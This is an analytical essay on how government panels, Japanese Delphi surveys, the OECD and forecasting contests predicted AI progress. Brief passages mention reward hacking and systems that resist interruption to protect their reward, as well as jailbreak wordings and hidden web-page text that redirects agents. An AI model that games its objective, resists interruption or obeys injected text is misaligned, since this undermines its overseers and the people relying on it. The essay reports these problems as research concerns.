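Arguably, events haven't refuted JASON, because by AGI it meant more than breadth. JASON complained that the word "autonomy" mixes the freedom to set one's own goals with the ability to follow complicated rules in response to complicated inputs. A South Korean robot sentry that asked for a password and could shoot anyone who got it wrong was an example of the second. JASON thought that such weapons were not even a small step towards machines that set their own goals.

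Today's agents can pursue a goal for many hours and choose the steps themselves, but a person normally supplies the goal, so on a strict reading of JASON they are still AI rather than AGI. Some researchers also doubt that they will lead to AGI. A report by the research organisation RAND, summarised by the American think tank AEI, gives several reasons why large language models might not. The essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists missing abilities, including planning at several levels, learning continually and being reliable, and asserts that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is too strong, because an agent that finishes a software project which would take a person a day must be doing something like planning. Continual learning is a better example of a missing ability, since a model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use.

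This defence supports JASON's definition more than its advice. The Pentagon had asked about systems that could cope with varied and unfamiliar situations, which a machine might do without a will of its own. A machine can also be dangerous without one. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, sent the White House a list of research topics, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reprinted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. The list included two problems that can arise even when people set a system's goal. One is "reward hacking", in which a system takes its objective too literally and finds a destructive shortcut. The other is that a system may resist being interrupted because interruption would reduce its reward.

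Policy discussion has since moved away from JASON's sharp division. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a January meeting of members of Congress and security specialists, who agreed that AGI was a contested concept. They thought the risks would grow as systems became more capable and autonomous, rather than depend on any single milestone.

### Warnings about failure

JASON's chapter on reliability has held up much better. In it, JASON raised concerns about what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability, verifiability and "attackability", and used a picture of a panda to illustrate the problem.

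A network correctly classified a photograph of a panda, with 57.7% confidence. Researchers then calculated which small changes to the pixels would push its output most directly towards "gibbon". The resulting pattern looked like random noise to a person. When they added a very faint version of it to the photograph, the image still looked exactly like a panda, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

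JASON attributed this to how neural networks learn, not to a fault in one program. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes three million numbers to describe, so it is a point in a space of three million dimensions. Photographs of real things occupy a tiny, intricately shaped part of that space. A network learns approximate boundaries between categories from a limited number of examples, so it will always be wrong in some pockets of the space. Testers cannot find them all, and nobody can work out the network's behaviour by reading its millions of parameters.

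The same is true of language models. People still find wordings that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and text hidden in a web page can redirect an agent that reads it. Developers have made such attacks harder, but they have no general way to prove that none will work. JASON added that meeting 80% of a need may be enough for a commercial product, but the military often needs the other 20% too.

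JASON was also right that leading research would increasingly be limited to large organisations with big data sets and "large farms of GPUs". It was less reliable on self-driving cars. In its summary, it wrongly claimed that policy was holding them back more than technology. But in its chapter on military uses, it correctly predicted that ground vehicles would need at least a decade of difficult work, because roads are full of slightly unusual situations.

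### "At least decades"

JASON gave no date for AGI, though the White House had done so three months earlier in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, which coordinates science policy across American federal agencies, defined general AI as a system at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It endorsed what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that such a system "will not be achieved for at least decades". The covering letter calls human-level general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years.

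The claim can't be judged until its deadline in October 2036. No system had met the council's definition by December 2026, halfway through the period, but a machine that does a research assistant's work under supervision is much closer to it than anything that existed in 2016. Few specialists would now call it "very unlikely" that a system will meet the definition by the deadline.

The council's wording was stronger than its evidence. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040, four years after the council's 20-year period ends in 2036. That is hard to reconcile with thinking human-level AI very unlikely by 2036. The council reasonably discounted the survey because AI researchers had a long record of optimism, and mentioned a 1957 prediction that computers would win at chess within ten years, when it took forty. But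 it also reported in a footnote that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, which should have made it doubt its own 20-year forecast.

In another footnote, the council said that narrow AI consists of separate problems, each of which appears to need its own method, and that this had made it infeasible to generalise any one solution. This was an accurate description of the previous sixty years but wrong as guidance for the next six, and JASON would make the same error.

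The report is much better on what to watch for. At public workshops, officials asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching. Some expected one system to handle a wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Some expected a single method to replace several specialised ones. Others pointed to transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to learn another faster. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn more quickly to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

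Nobody has built the housecleaning robot on the council's list, but the other signs had arrived by 2020 with GPT-3, which used one method to translate, summarise and answer questions and could apply what it had learned to new tasks. Anyone following the list therefore had good reason to revise the timeline within four years.

The council told the government to monitor such milestones, but wrote that concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. The government should deal with today's security, privacy and safety problems, and fund some research on the longer-term ones. This is sensible if very capable systems are decades away, but if they could arrive sooner, the right policies depend on whether the fears are justified. A government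 that expects such systems within ten years might want to test them before release or know who is training them, measures that would make little sense for simple systems such as spam filters.

The timeline grew longer as others in Washington repeated it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* told members of Congress that experts generally agreed general AI was "many decades" away. It came out in November 2019, the same month OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2.

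### What statistical learning was supposed to lack

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds the Pentagon's more speculative research. John Launchbury, the head of its information office, presented the agency's own account of where AI was going to JASON in June 2016 and to the public in a video the following year. In the text of the talk, published by Technica Curiosa as *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Launchbury promised a "level-headed" alternative to talk of machines overtaking people.

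Launchbury divided AI into three waves. In the first, experts wrote down rules by hand, as in tax software and chess programs. These programs could reason about narrow problems, but they couldn't learn and handled uncertainty badly. The second wave was statistical learning, which includes deep learning. DARPA expected a third wave, "contextual adaptation", in which systems would build models that explain how things in the world work.

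DARPA rated each wave on four abilities: perceiving, learning, abstracting and reasoning. Statistical learning did well on the first two but had minimal ability to abstract or reason, according to *Three Waves of AI*, brianhhu's (2017) notes on the video. In *Powerful But Limited*, DARPA's director, Prabhakar, called the second wave "amazingly effective" but said it had "fundamental limitations". DARPA acted on this view in 2018, when it announced more than $2 billion for a programme called AI Next. *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a set of slides by its deputy director, Highnam (2018), labels the machine-learning wave "recognize" and the emerging one "explain".

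Mönch's magazine article *Machines That "Understand and Reason in Context"* gives three reasons for the programme. Second-wave systems needed high-quality training data, adapted poorly when conditions changed and could not explain their results. All three criticisms were true of the products of 2018. Poor adaptation became much less of a problem when GPT-3 began to pick up tasks from a few examples. The criticism about explanation is still partly right, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. Models also still need data, though developers met much of that need with existing text.

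DARPA was most clearly wrong about reasoning, which Anthropic's top model needed for the physics problems it solved in 2026. Such models do much of what DARPA expected only from the third wave, yet they developed from the second and are still large neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data. One could argue that they are the third wave, since developers now train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers as well as on text, and give them tools.

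The idea of waves encouraged the mistake by making it easy to see each weakness of current systems as a permanent property of the method, which only a new method could fix. DARPA was still using the scheme when Highnam (2019) described it to a Senate committee in March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

### The Lords in 2018 and the Security Commission in 2021

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?* in April 2018. The committee's 13 members included a film producer, a sociologist and a bishop, so it relied on witnesses for the science. It chose to focus on narrow AI, the area of recent progress, and most of its report was advice on how Britain should use and govern it.

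The committee's boldest recommendation was that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless the system could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. The peers accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. The rule suits a program that approves loans or reads scans, because the kinds of decisions it will make are known in advance. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot that one person asks for a recipe and another asks about chest pain. The committee also proposed that AI should never have the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people, a danger that general-purpose systems share.

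Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. In a 2020 statement, the commission cited the pace of AI development as one reason to publish recommendations every quarter rather than wait for its final report in March 2021.

That report is far more urgent than the earlier ones. The commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade, and said America should stay at least two generations ahead in advanced chips. The National Intelligence Council, writing in the same month, missed the importance of these chips.

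The commission set a goal for 2025 rather than a forecast. It wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by that year, with the data systems, software and trained staff to use AI throughout their work. It expected this to require a long period of preparation inside government. The Pentagon did give its staff a general-purpose AI service in December 2025, but through a website that ran Google's Gemini. The commission also wanted the government to spend $32 billion a year on basic AI research by 2026, FedScoop reported. Congress provided far less, and private companies paid for most of the progress that followed.

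### Whom the panels heard from

JASON's misses can largely be blamed on its leaving out the companies building large models. Of the 17 people who briefed it, nine were university researchers, seven worked for the government and one, Peter Norvig of Google, came from a company. Nobody came from OpenAI, which was then six months old. Several speakers discussed general intelligence. John Laird of the University of Michigan, for example, presented it as a matter of "cognitive architecture", a designed arrangement of memory, reasoning and learning. Only one talk, by Laird's colleague Honglak Lee, had both deep learning and general intelligence in its title. A group that heard these briefings could easily conclude that general AI was a separate project from deep learning.

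The Security Commission did have access to companies that were scaling models. None of its 15 members came from OpenAI or DeepMind, but they included senior people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and Microsoft had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. The commission's remit was national competition, so it asked how the country could win with AI and spent less effort on what a particular kind of model would be able to do.

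The panels also shared experts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Launchbury briefed JASON and served on the all-government task force behind the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the companion to the White House report. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation also briefed JASON, and she co-chaired the task force with Jason Matheny, who later served on the Security Commission and was among those the National Intelligence Council thanked in 2021.

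Specialists also had a professional reason for caution, because inflated promises about AI had led to disappointment and funding cuts in earlier periods. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group told the White House that superintelligence was decades away and might never come, and warned that exaggerated hopes could provoke a backlash against research. The group may well have believed both claims. But researchers who remember a funding collapse risk more by promising too much than too little, so a panel that asks them for a forecast will probably get a conservative one.

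Later accounts left out JASON's qualifications. JASON had reported what most computer scientists thought about current research. In January 2017 the Federation of American Scientists summarised the study and remarked that sentient machines might always remain fiction, and Motherboard ran the story under the headline *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*.

The narrow-general division also became a way to limit the scope of a study. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), a defence research centre, said in slides for its own review of AI that it would address "Narrow AI not General AI". That is a reasonable way to keep a project manageable. But if general AI means a machine with a human-like mind, and narrow AI means everything that already exists, nobody is assigned to study a text predictor that is gradually becoming general-purpose.

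By late 2025, Congress's annual defence bill included a Pentagon committee to plan for AI "more advanced than any existing" systems (DefenseScoop, 2025). The committee's remit includes systems that approach or achieve AGI, but this wording lets it start work without first deciding which systems those are.

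## Japan's surveys asking experts when technologies will arrive

Japan's government asks thousands of specialists individually for their forecasts in a Delphi survey, which it has held about every five years since 1971 to help plan its science policy. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), part of the science ministry, now runs it. The eleventh survey looked ahead to 2050. NISTEP published the results in *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019), three years before ChatGPT. They include predicted dates for machines that hold conversations and write text.

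### How a topic gets its dates

Committees write the survey questions. For the 2019 survey, seven committees, one for each field of science, wrote 702 topics. They had 74 experts in all. Each topic briefly describes a technology or social change that the committees considered important and expected by 2050. According to the full Japanese report, NISTEP's *S&T Foresight 2019* (2019), the committees drew on information about current research and policy and on the 932 topics in the previous survey.

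NISTEP sought respondents from about 2,000 experts in its own network, some 90 learned societies and similar groups, and roughly 130,000 researchers in a national database, according to *About the 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019), its slides for a ministry committee. Respondents rated each topic's importance to Japan and Japan's strength in it, and chose policies that would help.

Respondents also gave two dates. The first, technical realisation, is when the technology becomes feasible somewhere in the world, which requires only that a laboratory can see how to develop it. The second, social realisation, is for most topics when people in Japan can get the technology as a product or service. For each date, respondents could tick "already realised", "by 2025", one of five five-year bands up to 2050, "2051 or later", "never" or "don't know".

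NISTEP received answers from 6,697 experts in February and March 2019. In May, it showed them the combined results and asked the same questions again, and 5,352 replied. For each topic, NISTEP published the median answer as a single year. Respondents had chosen five-year bands rather than specific years, so a one-year gap between two topics means very little.

### What the experts expected of machines that use language

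Together, several information technology topics in NISTEP's *Preliminary Delphi Survey Results* (2019) describe ChatGPT and its successors fairly well. The table compares five of these topics with what AI systems could do later.

| Topic in the 2019 survey | Technical realisation | Social realisation in Japan | By the end of 2023 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting wanted information from free text and conversation | 2026 | 2029 | Yes, in products | Yes |
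| Generating text, images and sound that seem natural to people | 2027 | 2029 | Yes for text, images and voices | Yes |
| Conversing with people without seeming unnatural | 2028 | 2030 | Yes in writing, but with long pauses in speech | Yes, in speech too |
| Translating film dialogue live, using both picture and sound | 2027 | 2029 | Live translated captions, from sound alone | Translated speech as well, still mainly from sound |
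| Replacing secretarial work, including carrying out budgets, arranging meetings and writing reports | 2027 | 2030 | The writing only | Most of it, with a person checking |

The first three arrived early. Respondents expected them to become technically possible seven to nine years after the survey, but they took about four at most. The forecasts for use in Japan were less accurate, missing by six or seven years, because ChatGPT worked in Japanese from the start and anyone with an internet connection could try it. In *New Trends in Artificial Intelligence Research 2025* (2025), another official body, the Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS), says that generative AI broke through in 2022 and that people call its spread to ordinary users the "popularisation of AI".

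The last two are harder to judge. An AI agent in 2026 can read a calendar, propose a meeting time and write the papers for the meeting, so the secretarial topic probably meets NISTEP's loose test for technical realisation a year ahead of the forecast. But the committee described a system that replaces the secretary and carries out a budget, and few offices would let a model spend money unsupervised. The forecast of 2030 for use in Japan could still be about right.

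These were better forecasts than those of JASON or the National Intelligence Council. The Japanese committees named the capability, and the respondents expected it within ten years. The timing helped somewhat, because the first round opened on 20 February 2019, six days after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

However, the respondents didn't think that machine-made text and pictures mattered very much. NISTEP asked how important each topic was for achieving a desirable Japanese society, on a scale from −2 to +2, and this one scored 0.74, below the average of 0.86 for information technology. The highest score in the field, 1.57, went to AI, robots and connected devices that would solve the shortage of farm workers, which is a sensible answer in an ageing country. But an official who used the survey to set priorities would have had little reason to prepare for generative AI.

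### A law-drafting system that reads linked data

One of the 2019 topics was a system that automatically writes and amends laws. Its group of eight topics, on policy and institutions, had the latest dates for technical realisation in the field, most often between 2031 and 2035. By 2023 a language model could draft a passable clause or, given the text, find the other clauses that an amendment would affect.

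The committee wrote that automation would follow once the state moved its laws from documents designed for paper to digital ones that use linked data, which labels each item so that a computer can follow its connections to others. People would first have to convert the law into this form. Language models made most of that work unnecessary because they can use the law as lawyers wrote it. The conversion would have taken years, so the late dates were reasonable for the system that the committee described.

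Respondents expected some of the delay to be legal. About 77% said that putting such a system into use would require new legislation or regulation. Models can draft statutes but still have no authority to amend them, so the topic is only partly realised in 2026.

### Many topics, one system

The bigger omission is that none of the eleven topics in the 2019 survey's data science and AI group describes a single system that can handle images, speech, conversation, text generation and information extraction. The survey has separate entries for these abilities.

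The list matched the way researchers worked. CRDS's *AI Models* (2026) explains that until around the 2010s, AI research developed in separate fields, with different groups working on images and sound, on language and knowledge, and on planning and movement. A committee drawn from such fields will naturally write a topic for each.

Only six topics in the 2015 survey named AI, and each described a separate application: a first diagnosis for family doctors, a portable AI the size of a lunch box, an AI that understands a conversation and joins in, a foreign-language teacher, a sports referee, and an assistant that proposes settlements in disputes. By 2026 a single chatbot on a phone could converse and teach languages well, and people also used it for medical questions and for help with disputes.

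### Why the dates came out late

Respondents gave similar dates to very different things. In information technology, 84 of the 107 topics had their peak for technical realisation between 2026 and 2030. Within the AI group, every median fell between 2024 and 2029. The experts gave 2028 for both natural conversation and a theoretical explanation of why deep learning works, though there is no obvious reason why a product and the answer to a scientific puzzle should arrive together. Many respondents who were unsure seem to have chosen a date about ten years away.

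The previous survey shows the same habit more clearly, because NISTEP let people name any year from 2015 to 2050. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba (2016) found that the median year for technical realisation was exactly 2020 or 2025 for 607 of 931 topics.

Yokoo and Koshiba mainly wanted to know how a second round changes experts' answers. NISTEP got answers from 4,309 experts in September 2014 and from 1,933 of them when it asked again in October. Their ratings of importance hardly changed, but the median date for technical realisation moved later in 22% of topics, usually by two or three years, and earlier in only 6%. The range containing the middle half of the dates also narrowed in 41% of topics for technical realisation and in 57% for social realisation, often to about five years.

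Most people kept their original dates. Those who changed mainly moved towards the most common answer, so people who had named an early year chose a later one, and people who had named a very late year chose an earlier one, sometimes by ten years or more. Dropout may also explain part of the overall shift, since more than half of the first group left and the people who stayed differed somewhat from those who didn't. But when Yokoo and Koshiba looked only at people who had answered twice, the dates still changed in 20 to 30% of topics.

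A second survey round pulls early predicted dates towards the middle, which improves the forecast if those dates come from enthusiasts who have overlooked a difficulty. With language models the early dates were closer to the truth, so a second round would have made the forecast worse. Yokoo and Koshiba give an older example. In 1986 physicists discovered materials that conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than expected. A few months earlier, some survey respondents had written comments suggesting that this might happen soon, but the combined result left them out.

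For this reason, NISTEP published the first-round answers in 2015, hoping to keep the range of opinion visible. In 2019 it went back to publishing the second round, but this change can explain only part of the error on AI. Even if the second round had delayed the date for natural conversation by three years, a large shift by the standards of the earlier survey, the first-round date would have been 2025, still two or three years late.

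The choice of respondents may also have affected the forecasts. In 2014, 40% of first-round respondents in information technology worked in companies or elsewhere outside universities and public institutes. In the final round of 2019, only 22% did, and 69% were academics. JASON had also heard from very few people in industry, where the largest models were being built. But this explanation is fairly weak for Japan, because few Japanese companies were training large language models in 2019 either.

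### What a two-thirds success rate measures

Japan is unusual in checking its old forecasts. Yokoo and Koshiba report that about two-thirds of the topics in the first five surveys, from 1971 to 1992, had come true, and take this as a sign that the method is useful. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the Status of Realization of Future Science and Technology* (2022), a later check for NISTEP, covered 1,596 topics from the fifth to the seventh surveys. Staff looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, sent doubtful cases to NISTEP's network of experts and asked specialists to settle the rest. They judged about 70% of the topics wholly or partly realised. The sample included 147 topics that an earlier check had marked as unrealised, which made a high rate less likely.

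The standard was generous, though. The checkers counted a topic as partly realised if some of its parts had come true, or if its wording was unclear and something like it had happened to a degree. They also asked only whether a technology existed when they looked, which was 20 years or more after most of the surveys, and not whether it had arrived by the forecast year. A technology that experts expected in 2005 and that arrived in 2020 therefore counts as a success. The three language topics that arrived early will eventually count as successes too, although the experts were wrong by years on each.

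This probably explains why the Japanese figure is much higher than the one Kott and Perconti collected for forecasts that named the year of an event. The two figures measure different things. The Japanese figure is good evidence that the committees rarely write about things that turn out to be impossible.

The share of topics that came true doesn't measure what the committees left out. If a committee writes 100 topics and 70 come true, its success rate is 70% whether or not the list included the most important invention of the next twenty years, because an invention that nobody wrote down can't count as a miss. The committees also start from things they expect to happen, and a cautious committee could raise its score by choosing small, safe steps in technologies that already have funding. A fair test would list the technologies that turned out to matter and count how many of them the committees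 had included.

Single general-purpose models would be near the top of such a list today. The committees for the 2019 survey included topics on most of the individual capabilities of these models, but none on a single model that combined them. A success rate calculated topic by topic doesn't reflect that omission.

### Counting the topics that name AI

In *Changes in Science and Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence* (November 2025), the NISTEP researchers Kishimoto and Tomizawa searched a database of some 10,000 survey topics for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent. They found 13 matching topics in the fourth survey, in 1987, then 14, 10, 5 and 1 in the next four, and none in the ninth, in 2010. The number rose to 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025.

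Kishimoto and Tomizawa connect the two peaks with two booms in AI research, one that began around 1980 and another around 2010. The committees write their topics a few years before publication, so the count lags behind each boom. In the 1980s and 1990s, the committees included topics on artificial intelligence made by joining computer chips to living cells and on a workstation that would do a secretary's job. The secretary topic reappeared in 2019 after more than 25 years, but the topic on chips and living cells did not.

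This is the pattern one would expect if committees write about the research that people around them are doing and funding, and it is a serious weakness in a survey that looks thirty years ahead. The number of AI topics reached zero, out of 832, in 2010. Officials could have used a warning most at that time, two years before the ImageNet result that set off the current period of progress. By the time the committees wrote 29 AI topics, most newspaper readers had already heard that AI was important.

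These keyword counts need careful reading because the surveys differ in length and the search misses topics that describe AI without naming it. The increase from 29 topics to 44 is only from about 4% of the list to about 5%. Of the five language topics in the table above, only the one on secretarial work contains the term. The other four, including the one closest to a forecast of ChatGPT, are not among the 29. The count for 2010 is zero because the committees avoided the term, which was out of fashion, but they may still have written about translation or speech under other names.

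The search also picks up topics in which AI plays a small part. The 2019 count includes topics on breeding crops faster, warning people of extreme heat and predicting faults in aircraft. These are real uses of AI, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone expected AI itself to change. A better measure would separate topics about what AI will be able to do from those that only mention it as a tool, but someone would have to read them all.

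### Superhuman AI joins the list

The twelfth survey was the first that NISTEP designed after the release of ChatGPT. According to NISTEP's *Request for Cooperation with the First Delphi Questionnaire* (2024), the survey's committees drafted about 836 topics, looking ahead to 2055. Experts answered them in the summer of 2024. NISTEP's *Request for Cooperation with the 12th Science and Technology Foresight* (2024) shows that the name of the information technology field now began with "AI". The results came out in May 2025.

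Two of the new topics go well beyond any of the 78 topics naming AI in the earlier surveys. One is a general-purpose AI that is better than human experts. The other is a set of measures for responding to the "singularity", here meaning the creation of an AI that surpasses people. The committees came closest in ambition in 1987 and 1992, when they wrote about an AI that imitates the brain's thought processes, but they did not describe it as surpassing people or as requiring a government response.

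The 2019 survey had two topics about AI's effect on society as a whole. Respondents expected that by 2036 AI would be able to automate most work and about 30% of working-age people would not work. They also expected society to agree by 2035 on how people and machines should live together, with new laws and a new version of the "three principles" for machines, which seems to refer to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Both dates are still ahead. The second topic implies that governments will need rules for AI in general, which was far-sighted for 2019. But it describes a stable society in which people and machines cooperate, and does not mention a catastrophe that the rules would prevent.

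The committees added AI that surpasses people to their topic lists only after ChatGPT's release, when governments had begun holding summits on it. This fits the pattern of the keyword counts. The timing could also be a reasonable response to new evidence, and a list that ignored the events of 2023 would have been worse.

Before the survey, NISTEP collected more than 2,300 answers from its expert network about technologies worth watching. *The 12th Science and Technology Foresight* (Kurogi, 2025) found that AI came up often, including among people in disciplines other than computer science. But none of the five topics that respondents to the main survey rated most important mentions AI. The science journalist Koiwai (2026) lists these as recycling in battery manufacture, managing floods in cities, warning of breaches in river embankments, keeping intruders out of control systems, and forecasting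 weather and disasters. In Kishimoto and Tomizawa's list, the committees' measures for responding to the singularity scored 78, while a topic on using AI to create jobs and halve working hours scored 86.

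## Forecasts of AI's test scores, inside and outside government

NISTEP asked its experts when whole technologies would arrive, and people can still disagree about whether some of them have. Exams leave less room for disagreement because they have marking schemes. In 2016, 2021 and 2022, the OECD asked computer scientists which questions in its exams for adults AI could already answer, and which it would be able to answer by 2026. Private forecasters also predicted AI's test scores in those years, so it is possible to check whether the official advisers were less accurate.

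### Could a machine pass the OECD's adult tests?

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests people aged 16 to 65 in 39 countries and economies on the reading and arithmetic of ordinary life. The literacy test has 57 questions about texts such as job adverts, emails and newspaper articles. The numeracy test has 56 questions, many with charts, maps or pictures. One of them shows a logbook of the miles a salesperson has travelled on work trips, and asks how much the employer owes for the last trip. The answer is:

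miles travelled × payment per mile + fixed daily payment

In 2016 the OECD brought 11 computer scientists together for two days and asked them whether the AI of the day could answer each test question. They could reply yes, no or maybe. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) describes a second round, held in December 2021. Another panel of 11, including six people from the first, rated every question online, from 0% (confident that AI could not answer it) to 100% (confident that it could). They then discussed the results for four hours and could revise their ratings, but none did.

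The experts had to imagine a research team with a year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the tests. The team would build one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions.

To turn the ratings into a score, the OECD counted 75% and 100% as yes and 0% and 25% as no, and dropped the "maybe" and "don't know" answers. A question counted as solvable if more than half of the remaining experts said yes, whether the vote was six to five or unanimous. In literacy, the panel reached a majority on 54 of the 57 questions, and the majority said yes on 43 of those, which gives the published figure of 80%.

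The same rule gives 55% for 2016, so literacy had improved by 25 percentage points in five years. The biggest gain was on the hardest questions, which involve long texts with misleading details. The share of these judged solvable rose from 20% to 70%, but the panel reached a majority on only ten of them in 2021, so the 70% represents seven questions. By the panel's judgement, AI could already read better than most people, since an average adult can answer 50% of the literacy questions, according to the OECD. The OECD's figure for numeracy is 57%.

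The OECD attributed the improvement to large language models, and the experts often had GPT-3 in mind when they gave their ratings. The National Intelligence Council had left such models out of *Global Trends 2040* nine months earlier.

### Why the numeracy ratings split

The numeracy score was about two-thirds, 14 points lower than in 2016. AI had not got worse at arithmetic in those five years, so the experts must have been judging it differently.

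The experts disagreed about what they were rating. Some imagined a separate program for each question. For the logbook question, such a program only has to find the right numbers in a table and apply a formula, and a team with enough similar tables could train one to do it. Others imagined a single system that could handle the logbook, a map, a bar chart and any similar question that wasn't in the test, and doubted that anyone could build it with the techniques of 2021. By the OECD's count, five of the 15 experts who eventually rated numeracy had average ratings of 20% or lower, and four had averages of 80% or higher. At least two-thirds of the experts agreed on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions, compared with 48 of the 57 in literacy.

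Vasile Rus, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis who sat on both panels, estimated in 2016 that AI could solve 70% of the numeracy questions. In 2021 Rus's estimate was only 2%, because Rus assumed a much more general system the second time. Four of the other five returning experts raised their ratings. As a group, the six returning experts saw progress at every level of difficulty, so the apparent decline mostly reflects who was on the panel and how they read the instructions.

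The OECD tried to settle the matter in September 2022 by recruiting four specialists in AI and mathematics. It gave them more sample questions and asked each to describe one system that could take the whole test. They understood the task in the same way but gave very different ratings, because AI was improving so quickly that the hypothetical year of development now made a large difference. Three thought a project begun then would probably succeed within the year. The fourth gave low ratings because no existing system could pass, but expected one to pass within about a year.

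This division between narrow and general AI had misled JASON, but the OECD's experts got further with it because they discussed how to build a general system. One optimist proposed a program that would recognise each type of question and send it to a specialist program. Another expert wanted to build separate components for language, images, analogies and problem solving, then join them together. Some pessimists described a single model trained on many kinds of task, using both text and images, but gave low ratings in 2021 because such models were still at an early stage. AI companies later built something close to what these pessimists had described.

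### Marking the forecasts for 2026

The OECD collected all these ratings before ChatGPT came out but published them in 2023. The OECD notes in its summary that the assessment covers progress only up to mid-2022. The two-thirds figure is therefore not an assessment of ChatGPT, though readers in 2023 could have mistaken it for one.

Only three members of the 2016 panel made forecasts for 2026, according to the OECD's *Assessment of computer capabilities to answer questions*. They expected AI to solve 91% of the moderately hard literacy questions by then and 80% of the hardest. In numeracy, they expected 86% and 40%. The 40% figure was lower than the full panel's rating of what AI could already do, because the three forecasters were the panel's main sceptics about numeracy. In the second round, the majority expected AI to be able to solve every question in both tests by 2026.

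The best early evidence comes from another of the OECD's exams, the PISA tests for 15-year-olds. In reading, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, answered 73% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 85% correctly in March 2023. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that both did better than students. But in mathematics, GPT-3.5 solved 35% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 40%, while students averaged 51%, according to the OECD's *Putting AI to the test*.

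The 2021 panel therefore seems to have been about right on reading but too optimistic on numeracy. It had rated AI above the average adult in numeracy, but more than a year later GPT-4 still scored below the average 15-year-old. The comparison is rough because the tests differ and nobody had spent $1 million preparing GPT-4 for PISA. The public also could not yet give GPT-4 images, and many PISA questions use diagrams.

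The forecast for 2026 has almost certainly come true for text, and very nearly for everything else. Models that solve research problems in mathematics can also work out a travel claim. This judgment is based on much harder tests of other kinds, and a model might still misread an unusual picture. In 2016 the experts gave their lowest rating to a question about counting bottles in a photograph, because the packaging hides many of them. The three forecasters in 2016 were too pessimistic, especially about the hardest numeracy questions.

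However, the second panel had an easier question than predicting the score on a particular day, where a forecast can be too high or too low. The panel predicted only that AI would pass both tests by a given year, so its forecast would still have been correct if AI had passed them in 2023.

### A contest to predict scores

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of that kind in August 2021. Entrants on the forecasting site Hypermind predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. The two most important were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from secondary school to postgraduate level. Dan Hendrycks, one of the four specialists the OECD recruited in 2022, had led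 the work on both.

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. Entrants expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025, and Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure surprisingly high. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the score reached 50.3% in June 2022. The MMLU result was also well above the forecast. Entrants had given full probability distributions, which showed that they considered both results extremely unlikely.

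Google's Minerva model set the MATH record, and Google published the result on the forecasts' target date. A day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Progress on a single benchmark can come in jumps like this, so how accurate a forecast looks may depend heavily on whether its target date falls before or after a jump.

Google built Minerva by training an existing language model further on a large amount of mathematical text. The model wrote out its working step by step and attempted each problem many times, and the researchers took the most common answer. Few people had tried such methods on MATH when the contest opened. One reader of Steinhardt's review pointed out that this should have led forecasters to allow for a large jump, and that scores on an older language benchmark had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

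The entrants may simply have been poor forecasters, or Hypermind's software may have hampered them by limiting how wide a range they could give. Steinhardt could check this against a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026, for which he had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50% by then, and Google passed 50% four years early. Steinhardt also thought that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the contest entrants. When his group released MATH, at least one person had told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

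Progress was somewhat slower than the entrants expected on one of the other benchmarks, which tests how well a system copes with doctored images like JASON's panda. They had overestimated how reliable AI would become, even though they underestimated what it would be able to do.

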